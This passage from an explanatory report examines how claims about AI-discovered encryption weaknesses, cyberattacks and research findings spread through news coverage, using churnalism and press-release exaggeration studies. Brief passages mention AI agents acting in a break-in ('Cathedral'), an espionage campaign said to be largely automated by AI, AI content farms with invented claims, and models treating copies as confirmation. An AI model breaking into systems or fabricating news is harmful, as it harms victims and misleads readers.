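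Mixing up these findings could lead to bad decisions. The lattice papers are a small reason for organisations to worry about the new standards, but the undisclosed weaknesses are a strong reason to adopt those standards sooner. Someone who confuses the two might conclude that AI has broken the new standards and that it is better to wait.

At least one outlet also misreported the reason for the NSA's advice. In *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Hale (2026) began by announcing that quantum computing is already "here" and gave this as the reason. The NSA did mention quantum computers as an existing concern, but the new development was the discoveries by AI companies.

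The two American notices also looked contradictory. According to the standfirst of *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026), the US government sees no immediate threat "but its own NSA disagrees". The NSA had signed both notices. The conflict comes mostly from the phrase "significant threat" in its separate notice. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) applies that phrase to the discoveries alone. In the full passage, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA was describing the discoveries together with the danger from quantum computers. A threat can be significant without being immediate, but the agencies could have made that clear in one document.

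### Guesses and market prices

With no algorithm named, experts started guessing. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and told people to assume the worst about anything using RSA or elliptic curves. The NSA had told operators to look for certain elliptic curves, including the common 256-bit ones, but still allowed larger curves and RSA for the time being. From this guidance, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred that the 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

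The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Matishak and Martin point out that none of the listed methods is approved for US national security systems, so the NSA might have listed them anyway. The security firm Bitsight read the list as a checklist for an inventory. But Google announced on 3 December that from March 2027 its Chrome browser would stop trusting certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites, if they use keys on one of those 256-bit curves. That fits Valsorda's guess, though Google may have had other reasons. According to the news site Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA.

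Johnson's (2026) CyberScoop article, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes an "information vacuum" that filled with dire speculation, including fears that banks were days away from being vulnerable. But Johnson overstates the companies' reassurance by reporting that they said their findings weren't close to breaking current encryption, when they had said only that there was no immediate threat to the public. Johnson notes later in the article that nobody has revealed whether the discoveries weaken the affected methods or break them completely.

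Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves to prove that a payment comes from the owner of the coins, fell 29% in four days. It traded at $60,587 on 1 December, according to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Lattice Cryptanalysis* (2026), and at about $43,300 on 5 December, according to The Rupture Brief. It rose to nearly $44,700 after the joint statement but lost the gain the same afternoon. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported for Axios, in *The world is not ending*, that shares in cybersecurity companies soared. An American official told them that "people don't need to hoard food".

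The fall in Bitcoin's price isn't evidence that Bitcoin is insecure, because traders knew no more than anyone else. Basis Desk's page shows a market index already at "extreme fear" the day before the NSA's warning. Rumours that AI was about to solve P versus NP, a problem with consequences for encryption, had been going around for a week.

Basis Desk, which labels its articles AI-generated, also claimed in a headline that CIRG had confirmed "Zero Impact on Bitcoin". CIRG's assessment doesn't mention Bitcoin. It is about lattices, which Bitcoin doesn't use for its signatures. CIRG also warned in the assessment that a quantum computer could break existing systems with far less effort than the new attack needs. The day after the headline appeared, the NSA warned of weaknesses in cryptography in use.

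### Should the details stay secret?

Customers can often install a software fix within weeks, but replacing cryptography takes far longer. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, and US federal agencies have until 2035 to finish. If the companies named the algorithm and described the method now, attackers could have years to use the method. They could also decrypt messages they recorded earlier, which no later upgrade can protect.

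Even naming the algorithm would help an attacker decide where to look, particularly one with a capable AI model. But other researchers already know from the announcement that there is something to find, and secrecy only helps until they find it. The companies wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs" as a reason not to hold back legitimate research. If rivals are that close, secrecy won't last long.

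Without an explanation, defenders also struggle to decide what to fix first. A bank with a small security team can't replace everything at once, and its priorities would depend on whether only the 256-bit curves were weak or RSA was too. The NSA reduced this problem by suggesting some larger versions of existing methods as a stopgap, which is useful advice even unexplained.

It is harder to decide how far officials should act on evidence that the public can't see, because the companies supplying it have interests of their own. Anthropic and OpenAI used their joint statement to defend AI research on cryptography when some people wanted to restrict it, and they consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". In its espionage report, Anthropic argues for continuing to release powerful models because defenders need them too. Either argument may be right, but the companies also control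 the evidence for the claims that make these arguments persuasive.

The evidence needed to act on a claim should depend on what would happen if the claim were false. Organisations already had to move to post-quantum cryptography because of quantum computers. If the new weaknesses proved trivial, hurrying would have cost them money and caused some mistakes, but most of the work would still have been worth doing. The NSA's advice is therefore reasonable despite fairly thin public evidence. A law that restricted AI models on the claim that 80–90% of an espionage campaign was automated would need much stronger evidence, because it might have no other justification if the figure were wrong.

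### What a trusted outsider can confirm

On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the undisclosed discovery was new and "valid". Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse also said it concerned algorithms in current use and was separate from the lattice work. He wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

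The British statement mattered a lot to anyone wondering whether the NSA's warning was hype, because the NCSC employs people who can judge such work and had no product to sell. But the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Martin's article doesn't make clear whether British mathematicians had checked the proof or accepted the NSA's judgement. If they had only accepted it, the British statement added no independent confirmation, much as the American Hospital Association's warning added nothing to Veriti's evidence.

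| Claim | Who confirmed it | What they had to go on | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage | Nobody named in Anthropic's report | – | The link to China and the 80–90% |
| Cathedral's break-in | Anthropic, the target | Its own systems | How serious it was and how much the agents did alone |
| Lattice attack | CIRG, NIST and Trail of Bits | Papers that are now public | Whether a better version could threaten the standards |
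| Undisclosed weaknesses | The NSA and NCSC | Confidential disclosures | Which algorithms are weak, and how weak |

CIRG's assessment of the lattice attack is the best confirmation of the four. The panel saw the papers themselves, gave reasons and a rough cost, and admitted what it didn't know. Anthropic then published the papers, so other cryptographers could check the panel's assessment.

A panel could do much of this for a secret method as well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that the HAWK attack is easy to verify because it recovers keys from a weaker version of the scheme in a few hours. An outsider could therefore create a new key pair, share only the public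 key and ask for a forged signature. A correct forgery would prove that the attack works without revealing how. Testing in private could also keep the algorithm's name secret.

A check that requires running the attack wouldn't work if the attack is too slow to run, which may be why Anthropic and OpenAI see no immediate threat in their attacks. For the AES attack, Green suggests a proof that a computer can check. A company can prove a true theorem that is much less important than what its press release claims, and Green warns that an expert still has to make sure the proof is of the right statement.

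An outsider's confirmation can replace public access to the method when readers only need to know that a claim is real. It doesn't help an administrator decide which server to fix first, and it covers only what the outsider examined. Whitehouse's statement doesn't support a guess about Bitcoin, and Anthropic's admission doesn't support everything Cathedral said about its agents. One of GTG-1002's victims could confirm from its own logs that the group broke in. To check the 80–90% figure, an auditor would need access to Anthropic's records and would first have to ask what it is a percentage of.

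## How much news is copied from press releases and other outlets

The MIT paper, the invented SQLite flaws and Veriti's mistake about ChatGPT are well documented because somebody noticed a problem and investigated. These cases can't show how often reporters repeat a company's claim without checking it, because hardly anybody traces the stories that turned out fine. Media researchers have looked for copying in large batches of ordinary news. They found a lot, but much of it came from news agencies, and less came directly from press releases than popular accounts suggest.

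### Two weeks of British news

Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008), in *A Compromised Fourth Estate?*, examined 2,207 domestic news items from five British national newspapers and 402 from television and radio, covering one week in March 2006 and one in April. The researchers, from Cardiff University, chose four quality papers and the mid-market Daily Mail because they expected less copying there than in downmarket papers. For each item, they searched for earlier press releases and reports from news agencies, which sell their reports to other outlets, then judged how much of the item came from this material. Britain's main news agency is the Press Association.

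| Share of items that came wholly or mainly from | Newspapers | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies or other media | 49% | 27% |
| Press releases and other public relations (PR) material | 19% | 17% |
| Any of these | 60% | 34% |

The first two rows add up to more than the third because some stories belong in both. The newspapers credited an agency for only about 1% of their stories. Of the 259 stories that seemed to come entirely from PR, 47% closely matched agency copy. In these cases, an agency reporter probably reworked a press release and the newspapers reprinted the result, so a reader who compares two papers is reading material from the same press release in both.

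Lewis and colleagues also looked for signs that reporters had checked claims. Only 112 of the newspaper stories rested on a specific factual claim, and 70% of those contained no corroboration. These stories are the closest in the study to news about a vendor's statistic, but the sample is small and the figure reflects only checking that appeared in print. If a reporter confirmed a claim with an expert but didn't mention it in the story, the story would count as uncorroborated.

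The PR figures are probably too low. Another 13% of newspaper stories looked like PR, but the researchers couldn't find the source. One publicist told them that mass press releases no longer work well and described giving short quotes to chosen journalists, which leaves little evidence to find.

The journalist Nick Davies, who had recruited the Cardiff team, used its results in his 2008 book *Flat Earth News*, which made the word "churnalism" widely known. Davies calls a story "flat earth news" when people accept it as true, and treat doubting it as heresy, even though it is full of falsehoods. He became interested in such stories because of the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. British newspapers warned of collapsing banks and dying patients, and Davies argues that the journalists had no idea whether any of it was true.

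A reviewer of Davies's book in the London Review of Books also overstated the Cardiff findings. The researchers found that 60% of newspaper stories came wholly or mainly from agency copy, PR or other second-hand material. Another 13% mixed such material with other information, 7% relied mainly on other information, and 8% were of unclear origin. The researchers found no second-hand material in the remaining 12%. The reviewer described the other 88% as rewritten agency copy and PR. The reviewer also claimed that "only 12 per cent of key facts are checked", but that figure comes from the 112 stories and covers only thorough corroboration in print.

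The sources that news sites copy from may have changed since 2008. For *Churnalism 2022*, an article in the trade magazine Press Gazette, Ponsford and Davis (2022) classified the first 100 stories that each of six British news sites published on one June morning. They expected more churnalism than in 2008 but found that PR and agencies seemed, if anything, less influential. Social media had become a major source; 14 of The Sun's stories came from Instagram and 8 from TikTok. The Sun objected that it publishes most of its original work later in the day. Ponsford and Davis call their count a snapshot, and it can't establish a trend because they didn't use the Cardiff team's method.

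### Why newsrooms accept the material

Lewis and colleagues explain the copying with the idea of "information subsidies", which the communication scholar Oscar Gandy wrote about in 1982. A press office makes reporting cheaper by supplying the facts, quotations and pictures. Gandy wrote that the aim is to "increase the consumption of persuasive messages by reducing their costs". The newsroom fills a page for less money, and the press office's message reaches readers under a reporter's name.

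A security company's subsidy may include months of research that no trade site could afford, a chart, and an analyst who is free to talk that afternoon. The information may be true and useful. But the company doesn't pay for the phone calls that might undermine its claim, so the subsidy makes the claim easier to repeat but no easier to check. The people who could object often have less money. In the Cardiff newspaper sample, business supplied 38% of the PR material, while charities and other non-governmental organisations supplied 11%. SQLite's creator had to answer the invented flaws in an online thread.

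Heavy workloads make it harder for journalists to turn down ready-made material from press releases. In *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, the longer report behind the 2008 paper, Lewis, Williams and colleagues found that national newspapers averaged 14.6 pages of editorial content in 1985 and 41 in 2006. They concluded that journalists were producing three times as much copy as 20 years earlier.

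That conclusion depends heavily on staff numbers from the 1980s, when few companies reported how many journalists they had. By the report's averages, pages rose 48% and editorial staff rose 39% between 1995 and 2004, so pages per journalist hardly changed. Some of the new staff worked on websites or on titles the companies had bought, so the load on the others may have grown more than that. The report's interviews are better evidence of pressure. Press Association reporters described writing up to ten stories a day, which leaves less than an hour for each.

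### How software detects a copy

The Cardiff researchers compared texts by hand. To compare millions of articles, researchers use software that cuts each text into overlapping runs of words, often five at a time. Suppose that a news site publishes this invented sentence:

"The company said hackers had made more than ten thousand attempts in one week."

The sentence has 14 words, so it contains ten five-word runs, starting with "the company said hackers had" and "company said hackers had made". To compare it with another sentence, the software counts the runs that appear in both and divides that count by the total number of distinct runs across the two sentences. The result, called the Jaccard similarity, is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no run in common.

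| Second sentence | Runs in it | Runs shared | Different runs in total | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hackers had made more than ten thousand attempts in one week." | 7 | 7 | 10 | 0.70 |
| "In a single week, attackers tried over 10,000 times." | 5 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| "Sensors at a second company recorded more than ten thousand attempts in one week." | 10 | 4 | 16 | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the software would flag only the trimmed copy, which presents a claim as fact by dropping the words "the company said". It would miss the reworded copy. The sentence about a second company's sensors, the only one with new evidence, scores higher than the reworded copy because it happens to share a phrase with the original. Word matching measures shared wording, so it can link reports that have different sources and miss reports that have the same one.

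*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) applied this method to 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share must be higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and many articles had their match in the rest. Of 150 labelled pairs, 52 were agency stories, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were other syndicated material, 8 reproduced the same press release or statement, and 1 was an aggregator's copy. The other 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

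Metales and colleagues then tested whether the software could detect altered copies. It caught 92% of the copies they had shortened the way a newspaper trims news agency stories. They also had three language models reword 200 articles each, and the software caught none of the 600 reworded versions.

Journalists also reword material from other outlets. *Rewrite the News* (2026) compares English-language articles from the Slovenian agency STA with articles from 15 foreign agencies in seven languages. It reports similar content in 52% of STA's articles, mostly in passages that journalists had merged or restructured, so a search for identical wording would have missed much of it.

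### French news in 2013

The working paper *The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2017, revised 2019) covers everything that 86 French news organisations published online in 2013, along with Reuters' dispatches in French, about 2.5 million documents in total. Software grouped documents about the same event and compared each one with everything published earlier about that event. It counted a passage as copied if at least 100 characters matched. The trimmed sentence above shares only 60 characters with the original, so it would count only if the neighbouring text matched as well. An article's originality rate is the share of its text that had not appeared before, so a 2,000-character article with 1,200 copied characters would have a rate of 40%.

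By this measure, 32.6% of the text was original. Half the articles were less than 14% original, but more than a fifth were entirely original. A second outlet covered a story within 22 minutes in half of the cases, within about four minutes in a quarter, and in under six seconds in a tenth. Some outlets post agency reports automatically. Articles from the outlets quickest to cover an event averaged about 26% original text, compared with about 40% for the slowest.

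The 32.6% covers only documents that belonged to an event, which were a third of the total. Cagé and colleagues left out the rest, including many local stories and opinion pieces, because too few outlets had covered the same subject. ITIF (2018), an American technology think tank, nevertheless presented the result as showing that only a third of online news is original. It added that other sites reproduce about a quarter of original stories "almost verbatim" within minutes, but the four-minute figure measures how soon a second outlet covered an event, whether or not it copied any text. The abstract of the journal version (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2020) dropped the one-third figure and referred to "substantial copying".

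Most of the copied text came from news agencies, whose customers pay for the right to reprint it. Excluding agency text, an average of 15.9% of an article's text came from a competitor. Outlets named the competitor they had copied in only 3.4% of documents.

The method also can't recognise a press release. If ten outlets print the same announcement, the first scores 100% original and the other nine appear to have copied the first. This matters because 84.5% of the events began with information that was already public, such as a statement from the police or a company. The method could therefore give a higher score to a site that pasted in a vendor's announcement first than to a slower site that called the maker of the affected product and quoted only part of the announcement.

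Cagé and colleagues also measured whether more original articles attract more readers, by comparing articles about the same event and adjusting for differences between outlets. An article with 50 percentage points more original text had 40% more Facebook shares and, by their estimate, about 45% more readers. Original text made up roughly a third of the content but between 45% and 61% of what people read.

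These figures don't prove that originality attracted the readers, because original articles may have been better in other ways, and the researchers had to estimate readership from social media shares. Cagé also sits on the board of Agence France-Presse, which sells original reporting, as the paper discloses. Still, the result suggests that a trade site may gain readers by delaying a story for an afternoon to make phone calls.

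### AI-written news

Copying became harder to measure once language models could reword a story in seconds. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025 through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-written. The share was 16.1% in science and technology and 4.3% in coverage of conflict and war. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles and found that only 7 disclosed the use of AI.

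Two of Russell's co-authors developed Pangram, a commercial product, but the evidence that it works is much better than anything KnowBe4 published about its phishing detector. Other researchers have measured Pangram's false-alarm rate at 0.08%, which would mean about 150 wrongly flagged articles out of 186,507. Pangram flagged about 17,000. This shows that AI wrote some of the text, but it doesn't show whether the text was copied or wrong. Russell and colleagues separately found invented claims in 41% of the articles labelled as fully AI-generated.

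Some sites publish little besides copied material. By March 2026, Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues had listed 3,006 "AI content farms" in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, produced for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells the data. NewsGuard says the number is growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. According to The Decoder, a site qualifies if much of its content is AI-generated, it doesn't disclose this, and its layout makes it look like ordinary journalism.

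NewsGuard also uses Pangram to find candidates, although its staff review the results. Its count and the newspaper study therefore aren't fully independent evidence of a trend. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports more than 15,000 sites in French alone, five times NewsGuard's total, so the two counts must differ in what they include or in how thorough the search was.

Content farms can also take over the names of real newspapers. Dupré and Christian (2026), in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites and Turns Them Into AI-Powered*, describe how Brown Brothers Media bought failing news sites and filled them with AI-written copy. Readers who remembered a site from before its sale would have had little reason to distrust it. Brown Brothers Media stopped publishing in September 2026, at least temporarily, after their investigation.

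Programs that summarise the news can repeat claims from sites that pose as local newspapers. Huo (2026) found in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT's answers drew on such sites, whose origins were unknown, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

An AI summariser may also mistake copies of a story for independent confirmation. Metales and colleagues gave language models false claims about invented people, attributed to invented news outlets. The small model Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims when given one report and 71% when given three identical copies from different outlets. Another small model, phi4, went from 21% to 90%. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, went from 64% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers added a note that the copies all came from one agency story, Gemini accepted none of the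 claims, but the note had little effect on the small models.

These models are all old now, and newer ones may do better. But a program that summarises news about a vendor's claim seldom gets a note saying that five stories share one source, so it would have to detect that itself.

### When copying does no harm

Copying an accurate report spreads accurate information. One newspaper story in the Cardiff study relied largely on a police statement about a killing, and rewording it would probably have gained readers little. In security news, rewording has often made reports less accurate, as when outlets dropped "reportedly" from ENISA's phishing figure. An exact copy keeps the original's caveats, and it is misleading as evidence only when a reader counts it as a second source.

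Agency copy may also deserve more trust than a press release. The Cardiff headline figure of 60% combines the two, although agencies, unlike press offices, employ reporters and editors. Davies quotes BBC guidelines saying that the Press Association "can be treated as a confirmed, single source". But the agency's editor, Jonathan Grun, told Davies that its job was to report accurately "what someone has got to say". An agency that works this way can confirm that a company claimed AI was behind 80% of attacks, but not whether the company counted properly.

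Prospect magazine's review of *Flat Earth News* raises a harder objection by asking how reporters, who are mostly not specialists, can settle questions on which experts disagree. Charlie Beckett (2008), of the London School of Economics, also rejects Davies's argument in *Nick Davies' flat earth*. He calls the argument "wrong-headed" and points out that complaints about the decline of news were already widely accepted.

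Reporters often lack the expertise to settle a dispute between experts, but they don't need it to find out whether there is one. In 2006 an online finance company publicised research claiming that young people were becoming more impatient, in order to advertise its mortgages. Newspapers repeated the press release fairly uncritically. BBC radio's Today programme used the same release but invited a psychologist, who criticised both the findings and the practice of commissioning hasty research for publicity.

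Specialist reporters do correct vendors, as SecurityWeek eventually did with Veriti's claim about ChatGPT. In earlier research, Franklin found that well-funded daily newspapers with specialists resisted PR better than poorly funded weeklies.

Specialist knowledge isn't enough if the reporter has no time to use it. In the Cardiff study, 37% of health stories came wholly or mainly from PR, the highest share of any subject, even though national newspapers employ health specialists. Nigel Hawkes, then health editor of The Times, told the researchers that "almost everything is recycled from another source". Their examples of stories taken mainly from a press release included one of his own, about a league table of heart surgeons.

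### Measuring security news

None of these studies measures how reporters handle security companies' claims. The Cardiff team covered general domestic news, and the French study grouped few science and technology stories into events. Russell and colleagues come closest with their figure for science and technology, but it measures the use of AI rather than reliance on vendors. Security reporters might do better than average because they know the subject, or worse because vendors supply so much of their material.

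To measure how much security news is copied, researchers would need to take a random sample of vendor reports, including those that got no coverage, and collect every story about each. They would need to save the first version of each story, because some outlets correct mistakes without a notice, and the press release, so that the first outlet to copy it didn't count as original. Software could find exact copies, but people would have to look for reworded ones and decide whether any story contained evidence from a second source.

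The researchers could then compare stories about the same vendor report to see whether those with independent reporting contained fewer mistakes. This would test whether copying leads to error, which the counts of copied text cannot do. They would have to wait some months before judging the claims, and keep a separate category for claims that nobody outside the company could check. They should also record where each caveat appears, because readers can easily miss one placed far below the headline, as it was in most early stories about PromptLock.

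## Where exaggeration enters, and what prevents it

Counting copied text can't show whether an inflated claim began with the reporter or the press office. Researchers have measured this best in health news, where a press release usually describes a published paper, so they can compare the paper, the release and the news story to find where the claim became stronger. When British universities issued the release, most of the exaggeration in the news was already in the release.

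### Comparing the paper, the release and the story

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the papers behind them and 668 related news stories. Coders answered the same questions about every text.

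The coders looked for advice to readers more direct than the paper's, animal or cell results presented as if they applied to people, and correlations presented as causes. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is low, "might increase cancer risk" is higher, and "increases cancer risk" is at the top. A release counted as exaggerated if its title or first two sentences made a stronger claim than the paper's abstract or discussion.

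| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that had it | Stories that had it when the release did | Stories that had it when the release didn't | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Correlation presented as cause | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Animal or cell results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

Reporters also exaggerated when the press release had not. By these percentages, about 105 of the 261 stories on correlational studies overstated the causal claim. About 30 of those followed a careful release, and the other 75 or so followed a release that also overstated it.

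The paper is only a baseline and may itself be wrong. A reporter who accurately repeated an exaggerated paper would get a perfect score, so this method would have missed the error in the title of the withdrawn MIT paper on ransomware. In medicine, too, *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (2012) traces "spin", an emphasis on a treatment's benefits that the results don't justify, partly to the conclusions in the papers' own abstracts. According to Sumner and colleagues, only four of the study's 41 news stories had spin when the abstract had none.

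### Why 20 times the odds isn't 20 times as likely

The odds ratios in the table are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. Odds divide the number of cases in which something happens by the number in which it doesn't, while a probability divides it by the total. When the release overstated a cause, 81% of the stories did too, so the odds were 81 to 19, or about 4.3. When the release was careful, 18% of the stories overstated the cause, so the odds were 18 to 82, or about 0.22. Dividing 4.3 by 0.22 gives an odds ratio of roughly 20.

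Exaggerated news was 4.5 times as likely when the press release was exaggerated (81% versus 18%). The odds ratio is 20, but a reporter who wrote "20 times as likely" would imply a probability of 360%. The gap between the two ratios is even larger for animal research, where the odds ratio is 56 and the ratio of the probabilities is about 9.

### Four studies, mostly in agreement

Other researchers, several from the same Cardiff group, have since repeated the comparison. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 press releases from journals such as The Lancet and Nature. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) examined 348 newer releases from the British universities. *Overdreven gezondheidsnieuws* ("Exaggerated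 health news"; Schat, Bossema and colleagues, 2018), by an independent Dutch team, examined 129 releases from Dutch universities and teaching hospitals.

The results for causal claims are very consistent.

| Study | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated when the release did | Stories that exaggerated when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner and colleagues, universities, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
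| Sumner and colleagues, journals, 2011 | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| Bratton and colleagues, universities, 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Schat and colleagues, Netherlands, 2015 | 20% | 92% | 6% |

Schat and colleagues reported that an exaggerated release made exaggerated news 16 times as likely. That figure is a ratio of probabilities, and the matching British figure is 4.5. The British figure of 20 is an odds ratio. In the Dutch study, 34 of 37 stories were exaggerated when the release was, compared with 6 of 105 when it wasn't, which gives an odds ratio of 187. Only three stories in the first group were not exaggerated, so the odds ratio would change a lot if coders had judged one or two stories differently.

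The results for advice are much less clear. In the newer British sample, 49% of stories gave exaggerated advice when the release had done so and 60% when it hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice explains the unclear result. For example, if a study linked chocolate to better health and a reporter added a warning not to eat too much of it, the warning counted as exaggeration.

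The study of journals found a fairly weak link between exaggerated advice in press releases and in news stories. 46% of stories exaggerated the advice when the release did, and 25% did when it didn't. Few of the releases exaggerated their advice, so by these figures roughly three quarters of the stories that did so followed a release that hadn't. Sumner and colleagues conclude that the release appears to be the main source of exaggeration in news based on press releases, which their figures support for causal claims but not for advice.

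Findings also differ on whether exaggeration attracts coverage. In the Netherlands, 15 of 21 press releases with exaggeration led to at least one story, compared with 42 of 85 without it. The British studies found no clear advantage, and journal press releases with exaggerated advice got less coverage than those without it.

A study from July 2026 shows that press releases still tend to use stronger language than the papers they describe, although its method is cruder. Eagle and Sherry (2026), in *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, scored the causal words in 61 releases about CTE, a brain disease linked to repeated blows to the head. Of these, 39 had a higher average score than the paper's abstract. The release with the worst score, labelled "severe spin", contained only one causal word.

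All these comparisons are correlational. The press officer and the reporter might each exaggerate an exciting result independently, so their texts would match even if the reporter had never read the release. Researchers need to change the wording of releases to find out whether it affects the news.

### A trial with real press releases

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized trial with nine British press offices at universities, journals and research funders. The offices sent in 312 press releases shortly before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each to one of four groups. In one group, they suggested wording for the headline and main claim that fitted the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation and "increases" for an experiment. In another, they suggested an explicit statement of whether the study could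 show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions. In the control group, they suggested only an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

The press offices could refuse suggestions, and they accepted 41% of those for headlines and about 60% of the others. The researchers then coded 2,257 news stories without knowing which group each one belonged to.

They analysed the results in two ways. The randomised comparison keeps every release in its assigned group, even if the press office ignored the suggestion. The other groups releases by their final wording. That comparison shows more directly what reporters read, but it is correlational because the groups are no longer randomised.

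| What appeared in the news | Randomised: with suggestion / without | Correlational: release had it / didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Headline that fitted the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| Main claim that fitted the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
| Statement about cause and effect | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |

In the randomised comparison, only the four-point difference in headlines was statistically significant. It came from the group that got both suggestions, where 62% of headlines fitted the evidence, compared with 52% in the control group and 49% in the group that got only the wording suggestion. The trial was too small to test combinations of suggestions properly, so this is weak evidence that press offices need to follow both.

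The effects in the randomised trial were small partly because the control group was already careful. Before the trial, fewer than 10% of releases on observational studies warned that the study couldn't prove a cause. During the trial, more than 30% of drafts included this warning before the researchers had suggested any changes. The press offices may have been more careful because someone was watching, or they may have joined because they were already changing. Bratton, Adams and colleagues later reported a wider improvement in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020).

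A rough calculation suggests that some news stories picked up the explicit statements from the releases. The suggestions raised the share of releases with such a statement from 17% to 40%, and the share of stories from 10% to 15%. If the statements reached the news only through the releases, dividing the 5-point gain by the 23-point gain implies that about one story in five picked up the statement when its release had one. The correlational comparison gives the same answer. But the 5-point gain could be due to chance, so the agreement between the two methods is encouraging but not conclusive.

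Careful wording did not detectably reduce coverage. In the randomised comparison, 55% of releases got coverage with or without the suggested change to the headline and claim. However, the margin of error allows for a fall to about 46%, which is large enough for a press officer to notice. For the statements about cause and effect, coverage was 53% with the suggestion and 56% without.

A separate experiment, described by Bratton and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Trainee journalists chose among press releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and whether they included a caveat. Neither difference seemed to affect their choices, which they mostly explained by the appeal of the topic and the likely size of the audience.

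### How far corrections travel

Newspapers seldom tell readers when an earlier finding turns out to be wrong. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues, 2017) compared studies of the causes and signs of disease with later analyses that pooled all the evidence. Newspapers had covered 53 studies that were the first on their question, and the pooled evidence confirmed only 18 of them. Newspapers had published 234 articles about the other 35. The researchers found only four articles that told readers a later negative result had refuted the earlier claim.

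Part of the reason is that newspapers prefer positive results. They covered none of the 174 initial studies in the database that found no effect. Refutations usually find no effect either.

When a journal retracts, or formally withdraws, a popular paper, the retraction notice usually gets less attention than the paper. Serghiou, Marton and Ioannidis (2021), in *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric*, measured attention with a score that combines mentions in the news and on social media. Across about 3,100 retracted papers, the paper and the notice each got more attention about equally often. But among the 168 papers that had become popular, the paper got more attention in 156 cases. Some of that attention could have come from the retraction itself, so they checked 15 recent cases using only the paper's attention from before the retraction, and the paper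 was still ahead in 14.

The median time from publication to retraction was 457 days, and some papers kept attracting approval after they were retracted. One retracted study had claimed that attractive branding gets children to eat healthier school lunches. Of the 743 tweets about it after the retraction that weren't negative, 742 repeated the same sentence about stickers making children choose fruit over cookies. A retraction can also draw attention briefly. *Can tweets be used to detect problems early with scientific papers?* reports that one withdrawn COVID-19 paper had its second busiest day on Twitter when it was retracted.

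Retractions reduce citations by other researchers by about 60%, according to an estimate cited in *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (2025). The same review describes a paper that researchers were still citing approvingly 11 years after its retraction for falsified data. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) found that 53% of a random sample of 397 retracted papers had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. Most of them had few such citations, and one paper accounted for 637 of the 2,210 late citations.

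A late citation isn't always a mistake. A researcher may cite a retracted paper to criticise it, but this seems rare. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites an analysis of biomedical papers in which only 5.4% of the passages citing a retracted paper mentioned the retraction.

These authors could often have found out that the papers they cited had been retracted. The citation database that Gracia used had marked 392 of the 397 papers as retracted. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* attributes the problem to unclear labels, retraction notices that are hard to find and databases that don't index them properly. Authors may also copy references from older papers without checking them again.

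### What carries over to security news

Some of the security cases closely match the health studies. ESET's press release on PromptLock and Anthropic's web post on the espionage campaign both made stronger claims than the fuller reports behind them.

Often there is no fuller document. KnowBe4 never explained how its detector worked, and Veriti's blog post was the only public account of its 35% figure. Coders who compared the news with what these companies published would find errors that reporters had added but none that the companies had made, so a vendor could appear accurate simply because it had published so little.

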